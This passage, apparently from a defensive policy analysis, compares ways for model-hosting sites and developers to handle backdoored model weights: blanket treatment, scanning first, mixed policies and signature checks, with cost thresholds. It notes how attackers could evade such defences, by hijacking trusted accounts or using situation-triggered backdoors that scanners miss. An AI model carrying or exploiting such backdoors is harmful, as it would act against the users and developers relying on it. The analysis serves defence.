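The mixed policy releases only two more working backdoors than treating every model, with about 4% as many treatments. But this depends on the backdoors being concentrated in new accounts. If they were spread evenly over the site, the mixed policy would release about 19. An attacker who knew the rule could also take over an established account, as the attackers in June did.

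For that reason, a site should also treat the models where a backdoor would do the most harm, whoever uploaded them. These could include the most downloaded models and those that people use as agents with access to their files. An attacker could not avoid this rule by stealing a trusted account.

Another combination is to treat every model and then scan it. In the example, treating every model leaves ten working backdoors, and a scan that caught 90% of these would leave one. The 90% figure is probably optimistic, because a backdoor that survives treatment may also be unusually hard to detect. Partial treatment could also remove the signs that a scanner detects while leaving the backdoor usable.

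Scanning before treatment also helps because a scan that finds the trigger allows a more precise repair. Suppose knowing the trigger reduces the share of backdoors that survive from 10% to 2%. Treating every model without scanning gives up this improvement, so it costs less than detection-first only if L exceeds about 53,800 times T, instead of 10,800 times. A developer who scans first can use the trigger to repair the flagged models and give the rest a general treatment. The general treatment is worth its cost when L exceeds about 10,900 times T. Scanning costs so little compared with treatment that a developer could scan both before and after.

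### The best case for each policy

Treating every model is most attractive to a developer with one important model. Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent to millions of users, and treatment would cost $1 million, mostly through a slight loss of quality. If the chance of a backdoor is one in 1,000, treatment is worthwhile when a backdoor would cost more than $10.8 billion. If a scan would have no chance of finding the backdoor, that threshold falls to $1.08 billion. An attacker who could run commands on millions of computers might do that much damage, and a scanner built to find fixed phrases could easily miss a backdoor triggered by a situation. The developer should still test the treatment first on a copy with a planted backdoor, because a treatment that doesn't work at this scale would waste $1 million.

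A detection-first policy suits a site with many models that few people use. If treating a model and checking it for damage cost $10 on average, treating every model would be worthwhile only if a backdoor did at least about $108,000 in harm. A backdoor in a model with a few dozen users would rarely do that much. Detection-first is also better when treatment often damages clean models, or when the likely attackers use simple backdoors that scanners find easily.

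A company that downloads an official release from a developer it trusts may do best to leave the weights alone. If the signature matches, nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, and the developer's safety evaluations still apply. They would no longer apply after treatment. A bank in this position could instead spend the money on isolating the agent and restricting what it can reach, which also limits the damage if the agent makes a mistake or follows malicious instructions in a document. If the bank has to use a version from an unknown uploader, it has much stronger reasons to treat the model or find another one.
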